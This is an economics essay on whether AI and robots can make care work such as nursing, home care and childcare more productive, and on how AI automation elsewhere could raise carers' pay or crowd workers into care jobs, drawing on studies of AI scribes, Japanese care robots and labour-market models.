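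*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* also gives three reasons to expect slower automation in public services: the mix of tasks, people's preference for a human provider, and regulation. Only the first is about technology. The other two could change, since patients might get used to a machine for some things and a government could relax its rules. The paper's main scenario has automation advancing twice as far in private business as in public services, but that ratio is an assumption and doesn't come from exposure data.

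Treating care as stagnant is therefore most reasonable for home care aides, nursing assistants and childcare workers. They spend most of their time on physical help and supervision, which a language model can't provide, and the tasks it can speed up take too few of their hours to make much difference. The assumption is much weaker for nurses and teachers. They may become noticeably more productive for several years as AI takes over their paperwork and preparation, but even then care could become more expensive if the productivity of lawyers and programmers grows faster.

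## Can AI and robots make care itself more productive?

How much time AI could save in care depends on how care workers spend their time. In *Who Is Doing What in Home Care Services?*, Helgheim and Sandbaek (2021) analysed about 6,700 hours of weekday home care shifts in three rural Norwegian municipalities. For eight weeks, staff recorded how long they spent on each activity, mostly with a phone app.

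| Share of working time | Registered nurses | Assistant nurses | Assistants without health training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work with patients | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Driving | 17–18% | 29% | 17–18% |
| Administration, reporting and record-keeping | 38% | about 20% | about 10% |

The staff with the least training spent the most time with patients, so office software can help them least. If AI removed all the administrative work in the bottom row, a registered nurse could do 61 percent more of everything else, but an untrained assistant could do only 11 percent more. The 61 percent figure is optimistic, because nurses' administrative work includes phoning doctors and relatives and updating care plans.

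*How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026) reports on 177 nursing shifts that observers followed in five Italian teaching hospitals. Direct care took 45 percent of the nurses' time. The detailed figures imply that record-keeping took about 9 percent, talking to colleagues and handing over patients slightly more, and checking vital signs slightly less. Much of the rest went on medicines, walking around the ward and interruptions. The paper also cites an American study of 767 nurses in which documentation took 35 percent. The two studies classify activities differently, but the gap is wide enough to make any general estimate of how much nursing time AI could save very uncertain.

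### What AI note-taking saves

The best evidence is about paperwork. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a two-month randomised trial, 238 American doctors received Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than the control group, while those given DAX Copilot showed no significant change.

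The doctors used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits, which may have kept the average saving down. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut note-writing time for them by about a third. That would be close to the 36 percent reduction in documentation time that *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites for two emergency departments that employed human scribes. But the doctors with DAX used it slightly more often than those with Nabla did and saved no measurable time, so more use wouldn't necessarily help.

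A larger, non-randomised study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five American hospitals. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, adopters spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a 10 percent reduction, and saw half a patient more per week. Over five full clinic days, that saves 80 minutes, far more than half a visit usually takes, so most of the saved time did not go to extra visits. Nor is it clear that adopters rested more, since they spent as long as before on records outside working hours.

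Clinicians seem to feel better with AI scribes, though. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no control group, but *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes three randomised trials that also point towards less burnout or exhaustion. The senior researcher on the five-hospital study doubts that the minutes saved can fully explain the improvement. Perhaps talking to a patient is less tiring without having to type.

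Some clinics did treat more people or earn more. Health Innovation East Midlands reports on an evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine National Health Service (NHS) sites in London. Appointments with a scribe were 8.2 percent shorter but included 23.5 percent more direct interaction with the patient, and one emergency department saw 13.4 percent more patients per shift. In an American primary care study described in I.M. Matters (2025), "financial productivity" was 12.1 percent higher 50 days after clinicians started using a scribe. This is weaker evidence of extra care, because a fuller note can justify a higher bill for the same visit.

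*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence on how AI affects documentation time as low-certainty. The range around its overall estimate runs from a large time saving to an increase.

Nearly all of this research is about doctors. For care homes, *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 52 German nurses before and after they began dictating records into a phone. Documentation fell from about 54 minutes per morning shift to 39. The study had no control group, and the observers worked for the company that makes the app. Even if the result is right, the 15 minutes saved are only 3 percent of an eight-hour shift. The paper cites estimates that documentation takes about 30 percent of care workers' time, but the 54 minutes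 recorded in the study are only 11 percent of a shift.

### Routes, medicines and night checks

Home carers may save more time by cutting driving than by cutting paperwork. Helgheim and Sandbaek cite an estimate that route-planning software can cut driving time by up to 29 percent. That would free about 8 percent of the Norwegian assistant nurses' working day, nearly three times the share the German nurses saved by dictating. Many Norwegian municipalities were still planning routes by hand in 2021, so some of the easiest gains in care may not need advanced AI.

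Remote technology can also make some visits unnecessary. In Norwegian pilot projects, electronic support for taking medicines reduced the number of home visits by 35 percent and the length of each visit by 39 percent. A service that achieved both for the same patients would cut its visiting time by about 60 percent, more than any scribe could save. This applies only to visits that are mainly about medicines, because patients who also need help washing still need someone to come.

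Night monitoring is less of a substitute for staff so far. South West London ICB's *AI in care homes to reduce falls and hospital stays* describes a pilot of AI monitoring in English care homes. The pilot's clinical lead said the monitoring "won't totally replace physical checks". In a Japanese government survey, 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they went to residents' rooms less often. Monitoring can also improve care without saving any labour, for example by getting help sooner to a resident who falls at night.

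### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan is one of the few countries that use robots widely in elder care. In 2017, 26 percent of the 857 Japanese nursing homes in a national survey had at least one. Most of these robots are simple devices that do one job. The most common kind detects when a resident has left the bed or fallen, and others help staff lift people or help residents move around.

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of robots in care homes using differences in how many robots Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because homes that buy robots tend to be larger and have more staff anyway. Homes in prefectures with generous subsidies were more likely to have a robot for reasons unrelated to their own staffing, and labour market conditions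 were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies.

They found that robots increased the number of care workers by about 28 percent and the number of nurses by about 39 percent. All the increase was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. The number of permanent staff did not clearly change. Managers of homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

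These results are hard to translate into productivity because the survey counts workers, not hours, so two part-timers may have replaced one full-timer. Revenue did not grow significantly, which is unsurprising because the government sets prices and most homes are nearly full. The size of the staffing effect is also hard to believe. Without the subsidy method, homes with robots had only about 4 percent more care workers than similar homes without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with hiring problems are more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit. Still, a 28 percent increase is a lot to expect from devices whose subsidies were typically capped at about $1,000 each.

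An earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses and linked this to a lighter workload. If a job becomes less exhausting, employers may be able to fill it for less money. The nurses may also have worked fewer hours, which would lower their monthly pay without lowering their hourly rate.

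*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) used later surveys that also covered which tasks the robots performed. As robots took over more of certain tasks, care workers shifted their effort to work that depends on human contact. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that productivity and revenue were 2 percent higher after homes adopted robots. Pressure ulcers, which bedridden people develop when nobody turns them often enough, fell by 26 percent. Homes had 3 percent fewer full-time care workers, although total employment rose. These are correlations, and robots that help residents move around were also associated with more falls, according to Cato Institute's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. If the figures are taken at face value, residents seem to have gained much more in quality of care than the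 homes gained in output per worker.

A humanoid robot that could wash, dress and lift a frail person would change care far more than a bed sensor does. As of August 2026, Eggleston and colleagues say recent advances are bringing care robots closer to being reliable and affordable enough for wide use outside Japan, which implies that they aren't yet. Most care providers outside Japan have only experimented with them. Robots also create work for staff, who have to maintain them, deal with faults and help residents use them.

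### Why the gains run out

Savings on paperwork are likely to fade, as television's savings from cheaper transmission did. In *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) called this pattern "asymptotic stagnancy". It occurs when an activity combines two parts in roughly fixed proportions, and one keeps getting more efficient while the other hardly improves. The part that hardly improves eventually accounts for nearly all of the cost.

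Suppose that 30 percent of the work in a care service is paperwork and the rest is hands-on. If AI halves the paperwork, work that used to take an hour takes 51 minutes, and output per hour rises by about 18 percent. If AI removes the paperwork, the same work takes 42 minutes, and output per hour is about 43 percent higher than at the start. Better software can't raise productivity any further after that, because only the hands-on work remains.

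The table shows what happens if paperwork per client halves every five years.

| Years | Gain in output per hour since the start | Paperwork's share of the remaining work | Growth per year over the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30% | – |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 29% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 36% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 39% | 3% | 0.5% |

The software improves as fast in the last five years as in the first five, but by then hardly any paperwork is left for it to speed up. Someone who measured productivity only in the first five years might conclude that AI had cured the cost disease, much as economists concluded about services around 2000.

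Removing the paperwork would delay the rise in the price of care. If wages were the only cost, the price would fall once, by 30 percent. If care pay then kept up with a market sector whose productivity doubled every ten years, care would return to its original relative price after about five years. With market productivity growth of 2 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. That delay would be substantial, but 30 percent is a generous assumption for many care workers. If paperwork took only 10 percent of their time, as it did for the untrained Norwegian assistants, the delay at 2 percent growth would be about five years.

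### Rules, responsibility and time

Saving time doesn't always let a worker look after more people. If the law allows a nursery carer to look after at most four toddlers, she can't take a fifth even if an app now writes the daily report for parents. The children may get more of her attention, but output in child-hours stays the same. The nursery saves money only if she used to write the reports during hours when she didn't count towards the required staff-to-child ratio.

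Some care providers could legally employ fewer workers than they do. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three nursing home residents, but the average custodial home in the survey had one for every 1.2. These homes presumably keep the extra staff because residents need help day and night, and because homes that can't compete on price compete partly on quality.

In Norway, a medical board decides how many hours of home care each patient receives. Because the service is set in hours, a carer who works faster doesn't deliver more of it. Rules on who may do which tasks can also waste the time saved. AI might help a less-trained assistant do some of a nurse's tasks, but Helgheim and Sandbaek say it is unclear which medical tasks a Norwegian nurse may delegate, so a cautious manager will probably keep sending the nurse.

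The time AI can save is also limited because people remain responsible for mistakes. Doctors in the randomised scribe trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they had to read every draft with some care. The German app requires a nurse to approve each entry. As long as a person is liable for the record, paperwork will take some time, so the 43 percent in the example can't be achieved.

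The last difficulty is that people often judge care by how much time it includes. *The Road to Developing Standard Time for Efficient Nursing Care* (Al-Moteri, Alzahrani et al., 2023) treats nurses' time with patients as essential to better care. This is Baumol's point that labour is itself the end product. If a nurse saves fifteen minutes and spends them sitting with a dying man, care improves, but the number of patients per hour of nursing stays the same. Official figures may also fail to capture reductions in errors and waiting times, as *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (Haver Analytics, 2025) suggests. These improvements are worth paying for, but they don't make an hour of care cheaper.

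Teaching has the same problem. A teacher who uses AI to mark essays or plan lessons spends less of her evening working, but she still teaches the same number of pupils. AI tutoring would raise her productivity in the economic sense only if the school let one adult supervise more pupils while they learned from software. Few schools could do much of this with seven-year-olds, who need looking after as well as teaching.

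### When a machine replaces the carer

Asymptotic stagnancy depends on each unit of care needing a fixed amount of human work. The best counterargument is that this amount can fall because AI may do the job of some carers' visits, even if it does little to speed up the rest, as the Norwegian medicine systems did for some patients. An hour of a carer's time would still be as expensive, but people would need fewer hours.

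There is some evidence that AI can make medical care more productive. *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?* (2026) cites a cluster-randomised trial by Abramoff and colleagues (2023), which found that autonomous AI raised the productivity of a specialist clinic. Autonomous systems reach a result instead of advising a clinician, so they avoid the checking that limits how much time an AI scribe can save. They are well suited to reading medical images and test results, because patients want the right answer and may not mind who or what provides it.

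Therapy is a harder test because most of the service is conversation. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence in Positive and Existential Psychiatry* covers randomised trials of chatbots and social robots and concludes that these tools can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and loneliness. A chatbot can talk to one more person at almost no extra cost, so treatment of mild cases could move out of the stagnant sector altogether. But chatbots can relieve symptoms without saving therapists' time, because many users might never have seen a therapist. Those users would benefit from the added treatment, and the price of human therapy would stay the same.

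Robots can also help with some physical care. Some people who needed a carer to feed them can eat more independently with a feeding robot, according to research that Eggleston and colleagues review. If machines like this became good enough at washing, dressing and lifting, the 70 percent of the work that the example treats as fixed would start to shrink too, and productivity could keep growing for much longer. This is the main way the stagnancy argument could be wrong about care, and it depends much more on robotics than on language models. It also depends on whether people will accept a machine in place of a person.

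Even successful substitutes would probably leave human carers with the most demanding clients. Suppose a home care service visits ten people for half an hour each and two people for two hours each, nine hours in all. If machines replace the ten short visits, human work falls 56 percent, to four hours. The average visit by a carer now lasts two hours instead of 45 minutes, so its cost nearly triples at the same wage. Total spending on human care falls, but the cost disease continues as before for the two people who still need a carer.

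## Do AI gains raise care workers' pay or crowd more people into their jobs?

As long as most hands-on care needs a person, carers' pay will depend largely on how AI affects pay in other jobs. Baumol assumed that productivity gains raise wages. In the nursery example, the factory worker's pay doubled because her output doubled, and the nursery then had to match it. With automation, the factory may get its extra output from machines and pay its workers no more than before, in which case the nursery has no raise to match.

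### When output rises but pay doesn't

Economists usually analyse automation with task models. Making any product takes many tasks, and either workers or machines can do each of them. In the simplest version, all tasks are equally important, and an equal share of the product's price pays for each one. If machines do a share I of the tasks, workers receive the other 1 − I of the income, and pay per worker is:

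w = (1 − I) × Y/L

Y is output and L is the number of workers, so Y/L is output per worker. If I stays the same, pay rises as fast as output per worker, as Baumol assumed. If I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 50 percent, and pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent. If it grows by 10 percent, pay falls by about 8 percent.

The 20 percent is less of a hurdle than it seems, because the replaced workers can do other tasks. Suppose a company's work consists of ten tasks. Machines do four, and 60 people do the other six, ten on each. When machines take over a fifth task, the ten people who did it can join the remaining five, which then have 12 people each. If the company also buys enough machines to do 20 percent more of every automated task, output rises by 20 percent and pay doesn't change. Pay rises only if the machines cost less than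 the workers they replaced. If customers don't want 20 percent more of the product, some of the ten will have to look for work elsewhere, perhaps in care.

When automation is gradual, firms replace workers with machines once the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Pay could therefore stagnate for a while after a burst of automation and then start to rise.

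If pay stagnated in the rest of the economy, care workers' pay would stagnate too. Suppose output per worker outside care has risen by 20 percent but real pay has not risen. A nursery that matches other employers' pay has no reason to raise its own, so the price of childcare stays the same relative to goods such as kettles. There is then no cost disease, even though productivity has grown faster outside care than in it.

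### Why carers could become scarce

In this simplest version, each task keeps its share of income however cheap it becomes. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the scarcest one limits total output. Extra engines don't help a car maker that has run out of brakes. They call such tasks "weak links". If all tasks are equally important, output is:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

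Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and weak links require it to be below 1. With two tasks and a σ of 0.5, the formula becomes:

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If the output of each task is 1, Y is 0.5. If machines take over the first task and raise its output to 10, Y rises to 0.91. Y cannot exceed 1 however much the machines produce, because people still do the second task at the old rate. The share of income going to people who do the second task rises from 50 to 91 percent because the automated task has become so cheap.

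If the second task is care, carers become much better paid without becoming any more productive, as in Baumol's model. But Jones and Tonetti study tasks within industries such as farming and car making. Extending their argument to care assumes that households will put much of the money they save elsewhere into care, rather than buying more gadgets. It also assumes that machines can't do care work and that the supply of new carers is limited.

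Their historical evidence is encouraging for people whose work is hard to automate. In the American industries they examined, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, total factor productivity in American private business would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. These figures are preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when each task was automated, an approach they describe as a "heroic measurement".

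In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Care could remain a weak link for decades in the slower scenario, but in the faster one it would stop being scarce because machines could do it too.

A 2019 task model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones has the same two outcomes. Bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo considers the second case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Pay then can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a robot could look after a frail man overnight for $10 an hour,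 only families who preferred a person would pay a human carer much more than that.

### Why care could become crowded

The scarcity argument depends on the number of carers not growing much. This is more plausible for nurses than for home care aides, whose jobs are easy to enter.

Suppose 10 percent more people want to work in care and will accept whatever pay gets them hired. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, so people buy about 0.5 percent more care when the price falls by 1 percent. To sell 10 percent more care, providers have to cut the price by about 17 percent (1/1.1² is 0.83). If wages are the only cost, pay falls by the same percentage. In the nursery, the carer's pay drops from $20 an hour to about $16.50, and the price of an hour of childcare drops from $5 to about $4.13.

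Crowding therefore makes care cheaper as well as lower-paid, the reverse of the cost disease.

How far pay falls depends on demand for care. If the price elasticity of demand were 2, pay would fall by less than 5 percent. If people also wanted 10 percent more care at the old price, pay wouldn't fall. If they wanted 15 percent more, it would rise by about 9 percent.

The number of home care aides in the United States could quite possibly grow by 10 percent. That would mean about 430,000 more aides, equal to roughly one in six of the country's customer service representatives. In England, pay couldn't fall by 17 percent because care workers earn only slightly more than the legal minimum. Newcomers would fill vacancies first, which would be good for people waiting for care. After that, some applicants would not find jobs.

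Crowding may do the most harm to workers who were never exposed to AI themselves. In *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, Koca (2025) points out that a worker can limit her losses by moving to her next-best occupation, but she then competes with the people who already work there. Koca used German employment records from 1998 to 2021 to estimate how well different kinds of workers do in each occupation, and then simulated the effect of AI. In the simulation, generalists fared better than specialists because they gave up less by switching.

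### When scarcity outweighs crowding

Both effects can occur at once, and the two-task formula can show which is stronger. Suppose half of all workers do office work, half do care work, and AI takes over all the office work. The table shows carers' real pay, measured in the mix of goods and care that people buy and starting at 100.

| Output of the automated office work (1 at the start) | Care pay if no office workers enter care | Care pay if all of them do |
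|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 44 |
| 2 | 178 | 100 |
| 10 | 331 | 278 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 400 |

If the office workers replaced by AI all become carers, the number of carers doubles, and their pay depends on how much AI produces. If AI produces only as much as the workers it replaced, care pay falls by more than half. If it doubles the output of office work, care pay stays the same, because the greater scarcity of care relative to office work offsets the crowding. If it raises that output tenfold, carers earn nearly three times as much as before. Carers therefore fare worst when AI is just good enough to replace office workers but adds little to what the economy produces.

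These figures are calculated as if care were the only work left for people, which exaggerates both effects. They are also based on the assumption that whoever receives the income from AI spends it on the same mix of goods and care as everyone else. If most of it went to a few owners of technology companies, who can use only a limited amount of childcare, demand for care would grow more slowly, and the effect of crowding would be more likely to outweigh the effect of higher demand.

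### Carpena and Galle's estimate

Two recent papers estimate the outcome for the United States with general-equilibrium models, in which wages, prices and workers' choices in all occupations adjust to each other. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, divide workers into nine broad occupations and 270 groups by age, sex, education and region. In a simplified version of their model, AI affects pay in one occupation relative to another as follows:

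change in relative pay = (s − d)/(m + s − 1) × change in relative cost

The changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentages for small changes. Here s is how easily AI replaces workers within an occupation, d is how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and m is how easily workers change occupation. If s is greater than d, AI replaces workers faster than cheaper output brings in new customers, so pay falls in the occupation where AI cuts costs. Mobility spreads the effect across more occupations and narrows pay differences, but doesn't change the effect's direction.

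For example, suppose AI cuts the cost of office work by 10 percent relative to care. If s is 2.5, d is 1.34 and m is 2.9, all within the range that Carpena and Galle use, office workers' pay falls by about 2.7 percent relative to carers'. If m were only 1, it would fall by nearly 5 percent.

One estimate of AI's effect on productivity starts from a 2023 experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4 completed tasks 25.1 percent faster, and scales this down according to each occupation's exposure to AI. The estimated productivity gain is about 14 percent in administrative services but less than 3 percent in low-skill services, the category closest to home care and childcare.

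In the full model, which also lets hours and employment change, real income rises by 8.7 percent. About half of that comes from higher hourly pay (4.3 percent), and the rest from more people working and longer hours. Real wages rise in every occupation, from about 3.5 percent for scientific technicians to 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. Low-skill services have one of the two largest wage gains. Lower earners gain slightly more than higher earners, and the income of people who didn't finish high school rises by 9.3 percent. Women, who do most care work, gain a little less than men (8.6 percent against 8.9 percent).

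Under this estimate, carers' pay would rise by only about 1 percent relative to that of office staff. If carers' own productivity didn't change, an hour of care would become less than 5 percent more expensive. This would be a mild form of Baumol's cost disease, with no harmful crowding of workers into care jobs.

The result depends partly on the chosen numbers. Nobody has measured how easily language models replace workers in each occupation, so Carpena and Galle set s from studies of earlier technologies and data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Every occupation's value is between 1.65 and 2.66, above the 1.34 they use for customers' response. With those values, occupations that AI affects little will tend to gain relative to those it affects a lot. The 25.1 percent figure also comes from an old model. Larger productivity gains would presumably raise average pay more, but would also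 push more people out of office work.

### Althoff and Reichardt's estimate

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, are much more optimistic about low-paid workers, for a different reason. They use the career histories of Americans who were young in 1979 to estimate how well workers with different levels of five kinds of skill perform in each of 93 occupations. They then use several language models to estimate how AI would change about 19,500 tasks. In their moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time tasks take and can do 22 percent of tasks alone.

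In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI also makes tasks easier, which they call simplification. Someone who writes poorly can produce a decent report with AI's help, so she can compete for jobs that used to require good writing. Job advertisements provide some evidence for this. Since 2022, employers have asked for less expertise in the occupations where Althoff and Reichardt expect the most simplification.

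In the model's moderate scenario, average wages rise by 27.6 percent. The 90-10 ratio, which compares the pay of a worker near the top of the pay range with that of one near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. The worker near the top earns about three times as much as the one near the bottom before AI, and about 2.25 times as much afterwards. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow AI progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress. Simplification causes the narrowing, and without it pay differences would widen slightly.

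These results assume that everyone uses AI. Using surveys from 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adopting it costs between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. When they include this cost, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Since the average hardly moves while the gap narrows, some better-paid workers presumably lose. Althoff and Reichardt consider this version conservative because adoption should become cheaper as the technology matures.

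The clearest figures for care cover doctors, registered nurses and other professionals who diagnose and treat patients. In the moderate scenario without adoption costs, employment in this group rises by 11 percent and pay by 27 percent, almost exactly the average. As Baumol would have expected, nurses' pay keeps up with pay elsewhere even though their numbers grow.

For less qualified carers, the available results are for the total wage bill, which is pay multiplied by employment. The wage bill for nursing and home health aides grows by more than the 41 percent for doctors and nurses, as do the wage bills for schoolteachers and for the group that includes childcare workers. A bigger wage bill can mean better pay, more workers or both, and in this model the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most.

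Building cleaning, like home care, is physical work that is easy to enter. Building cleaning and maintenance workers as a group have the largest pay rise of all, and their numbers fall. This is probably because simplification lets some cleaners move into jobs they couldn't do before, so employers have to pay more to keep the rest. If the same happened in home care, many aides would leave for other jobs, and those who stayed would be paid more. For instance, an aide could use AI to do clerical work she couldn't have done before, provided that AI hadn't already eliminated the clerical jobs.

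Licences would prevent some of these moves. Simplification lowers the skill a task requires, but an aide who can answer a nurse's exam questions with AI's help still isn't allowed to work as a nurse. The model leaves out licensing, so it probably overstates how many people could enter nursing and how easily aides could move up.

### Will office workers go into care?

People mostly move between jobs that need similar skills, and AI tends to affect such jobs at the same time. A data analyst could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but those jobs are about as exposed to AI as her own. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) studies this problem.

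Fan rated 306 occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, then estimated how workers responded when earlier automation changed wages between 1980 and 2010. Workers moved much more easily between occupations that rely on the same kind of skill than between those that rely on different kinds. The elasticity, which measures how strongly employment responds to differences in pay, was 4.8 among cognitive occupations and 4.4 among interpersonal ones, but only 1.1 across different kinds of skill.

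As a result, between 20 and 50 percent of a change in demand for an occupation's work shows up in its pay. By changing occupation, workers recovered only about 20 percent of what they lost to automation, compared with 30 percent in a standard model that ignores skills. Fan also simulated AI spreading as widely by 2030 as earlier automation did over decades. In the simulation, moves between jobs at first absorb less than a third of the shock, and pay in exposed occupations falls sharply.

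If leaving office work is this hard, fewer people will move into care work. Carers' pay would then rise relative to office workers' pay, but mainly because office workers' pay had fallen. That wouldn't help nurses or teachers whose alternative was an office job.

Low-paid office staff are likely to move into care first. A call-centre agent may find it easier than a programmer to become a carer, because customer service depends heavily on dealing with people. Moving to home care at the median wage would also cut the agent's pay by 20 percent, compared with 64 percent for the programmer. However, anyone who has lost a job and can't find another may accept a larger cut.

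Nursing might attract students who would otherwise have chosen office or technical work. In Fan's data, AI could do 8 percent of the tasks of a licensed practical nurse (an American nurse with about a year of training), compared with 71 percent for an electrical engineer.

Age also matters in Carpena and Galle's estimates. They divide occupations into routine and non-routine groups, and find that workers over 46 respond far less than younger ones to better pay in the other group. Administrative jobs are classed as routine and low-skill services as non-routine, so an older clerk is unlikely to move into care. But managers and professionals are also in the non-routine group, which implies that an older manager could become a carer more easily than an older clerk could. That is hard to believe, so the model is only a rough guide to crowding in care.

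Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, develop a theory in which governments should subsidise AI until cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, then tax AI and subsidise manual work. They think the economy could soon reach that point, but they assume that AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay and don't estimate when it would fall far enough for workers to consider switching.

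Autor and Dorn found that displaced workers moved into service jobs when computers took over routine work. But the estimates of mobility in Fan, in Koca, and in Carpena and Galle all use data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they can't show how many people who lose office work to AI will end up looking after toddlers or old people.

### Why the models disagree

A third estimate, for Denmark, is bleaker for low earners. Koca reports that Smeets, Tian and Traiberman find AI makes lower-income workers worse off in absolute terms, while middle earners gain the most. He thinks a likely reason is their assumption that people buy hardly more of something when it gets cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between the products of different sectors at 0.2, while Carpena and Galle use 1.34 between occupations, and Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57.

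The difference determines whether exposed industries add or cut jobs. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 10 percent and the price falls by 10 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, customers buy 2 percent more, and the industry needs 8 percent fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.34, they buy 15 percent more, and it needs about 4 percent more workers. In the first case, displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and in the second, the industry competes with care homes for staff.

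Neither number can be right for everything. Companies may want far more software when it becomes cheaper, but households won't file more tax returns when filing becomes cheaper. Althoff and Reichardt also tested an elasticity of about 1 between broad sectors, and their inequality results hardly changed. But 1 is still five times the Danish study's figure. Koca adds that the Danish study's treatment of AI may lower productivity in some sectors, which would reduce pay for a different reason, so the study is weaker evidence for crowding than it first appears.

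If demand for a service is inelastic, making it cheaper with AI could also crowd more people into care work at first and leave carers scarce later, particularly if firms lay people off faster than households change their spending. For example, if tax returns get cheaper but people don't want many more of them, accountants lose work and some may enter care. Their former customers save money, and if they spend it on care, demand for carers rises.

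The two American models may make this transition look too easy. Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, so everyone who leaves one occupation starts work in another. Carpena and Galle allow for unemployment, but in their results AI raises employment for every group. They also assume that workers can move between occupations as easily as they did in the past. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, RFBerlin's summary of their paper, points out that if moving turned out to be harder, the effects would be more unequal, and pay could fall in some occupations even while the country as a whole got richer.

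Both models also assume that employers compete freely and that pay and prices can move in either direction. But a home care agency on a fixed Medicaid rate can't raise its aides' pay when nearby employers raise theirs, and if the local call centre closes because of AI, the agency can fill its vacancies without raising pay. Either way, its aides don't get the pay rise that the models predict.

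## Will people spend more on human care when AI makes other things cheap?

Whether care work has too few workers or too many also depends on how much care people want to buy. Care jobs disappear if customers cut back as care gets more expensive, but nurseries and home care agencies have to find more staff if customers have become rich enough to buy more care anyway. Baumol's equations fit either outcome because he assumed a pattern of spending in each of his propositions.

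### The price effect and the income effect

Suppose a family earns $40,000 a year and spends an eighth of it on 1,000 hours of nursery care at $5 an hour. AI then doubles productivity and pay in the rest of the economy, and nursery workers' pay doubles too. The family now earns $80,000, care costs $10 an hour, and the price of a kettle hasn't changed.

The higher price makes the family buy less care. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a doubling of the price alone would cut its purchases to about 707 hours. This is the price effect. The income effect works in the opposite direction. With an income elasticity of 1, doubling the family's income doubles the care it buys, from 707 hours to 1,414. In general:

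new hours = old hours × (income multiple)^η ÷ (price multiple)^ε

Here η is the income elasticity, ε is the price elasticity, and both multiples are 2. In the table, ε stays at 0.5 and η varies.

| Income elasticity | Child-hours bought | Share of income spent on care |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 871 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 1.0 | 1,414 | 17.7% |
| 1.2 | 1,625 | 20.3% |

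Each carer still looks after four toddlers, so the number of care jobs changes in proportion to the hours of care people buy. If care pay rises as fast as other pay, income and the price of care rise by the same multiple, and care jobs grow only if the income elasticity of demand for care is larger than the price elasticity.

If care pay rises more slowly than other pay, care jobs grow more easily. Suppose care pay rises by only 40 percent, so that care costs $7 an hour. With both elasticities at 0.5, the family buys about 1,195 hours instead of 1,000. Some of the growth in care jobs would then come from carers earning less relative to other workers.

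### What people bought as they got richer

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2021), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated income and price effects using household surveys from the United States and India and data on 39 countries since the Second World War. They conclude that income effects account for most of the movement of jobs between farming, manufacturing and services within countries. For the average American household, a 1 percent rise in total spending was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percent in spending on services, 0.8 percent on manufactured goods and 0.4 percent on farm products.

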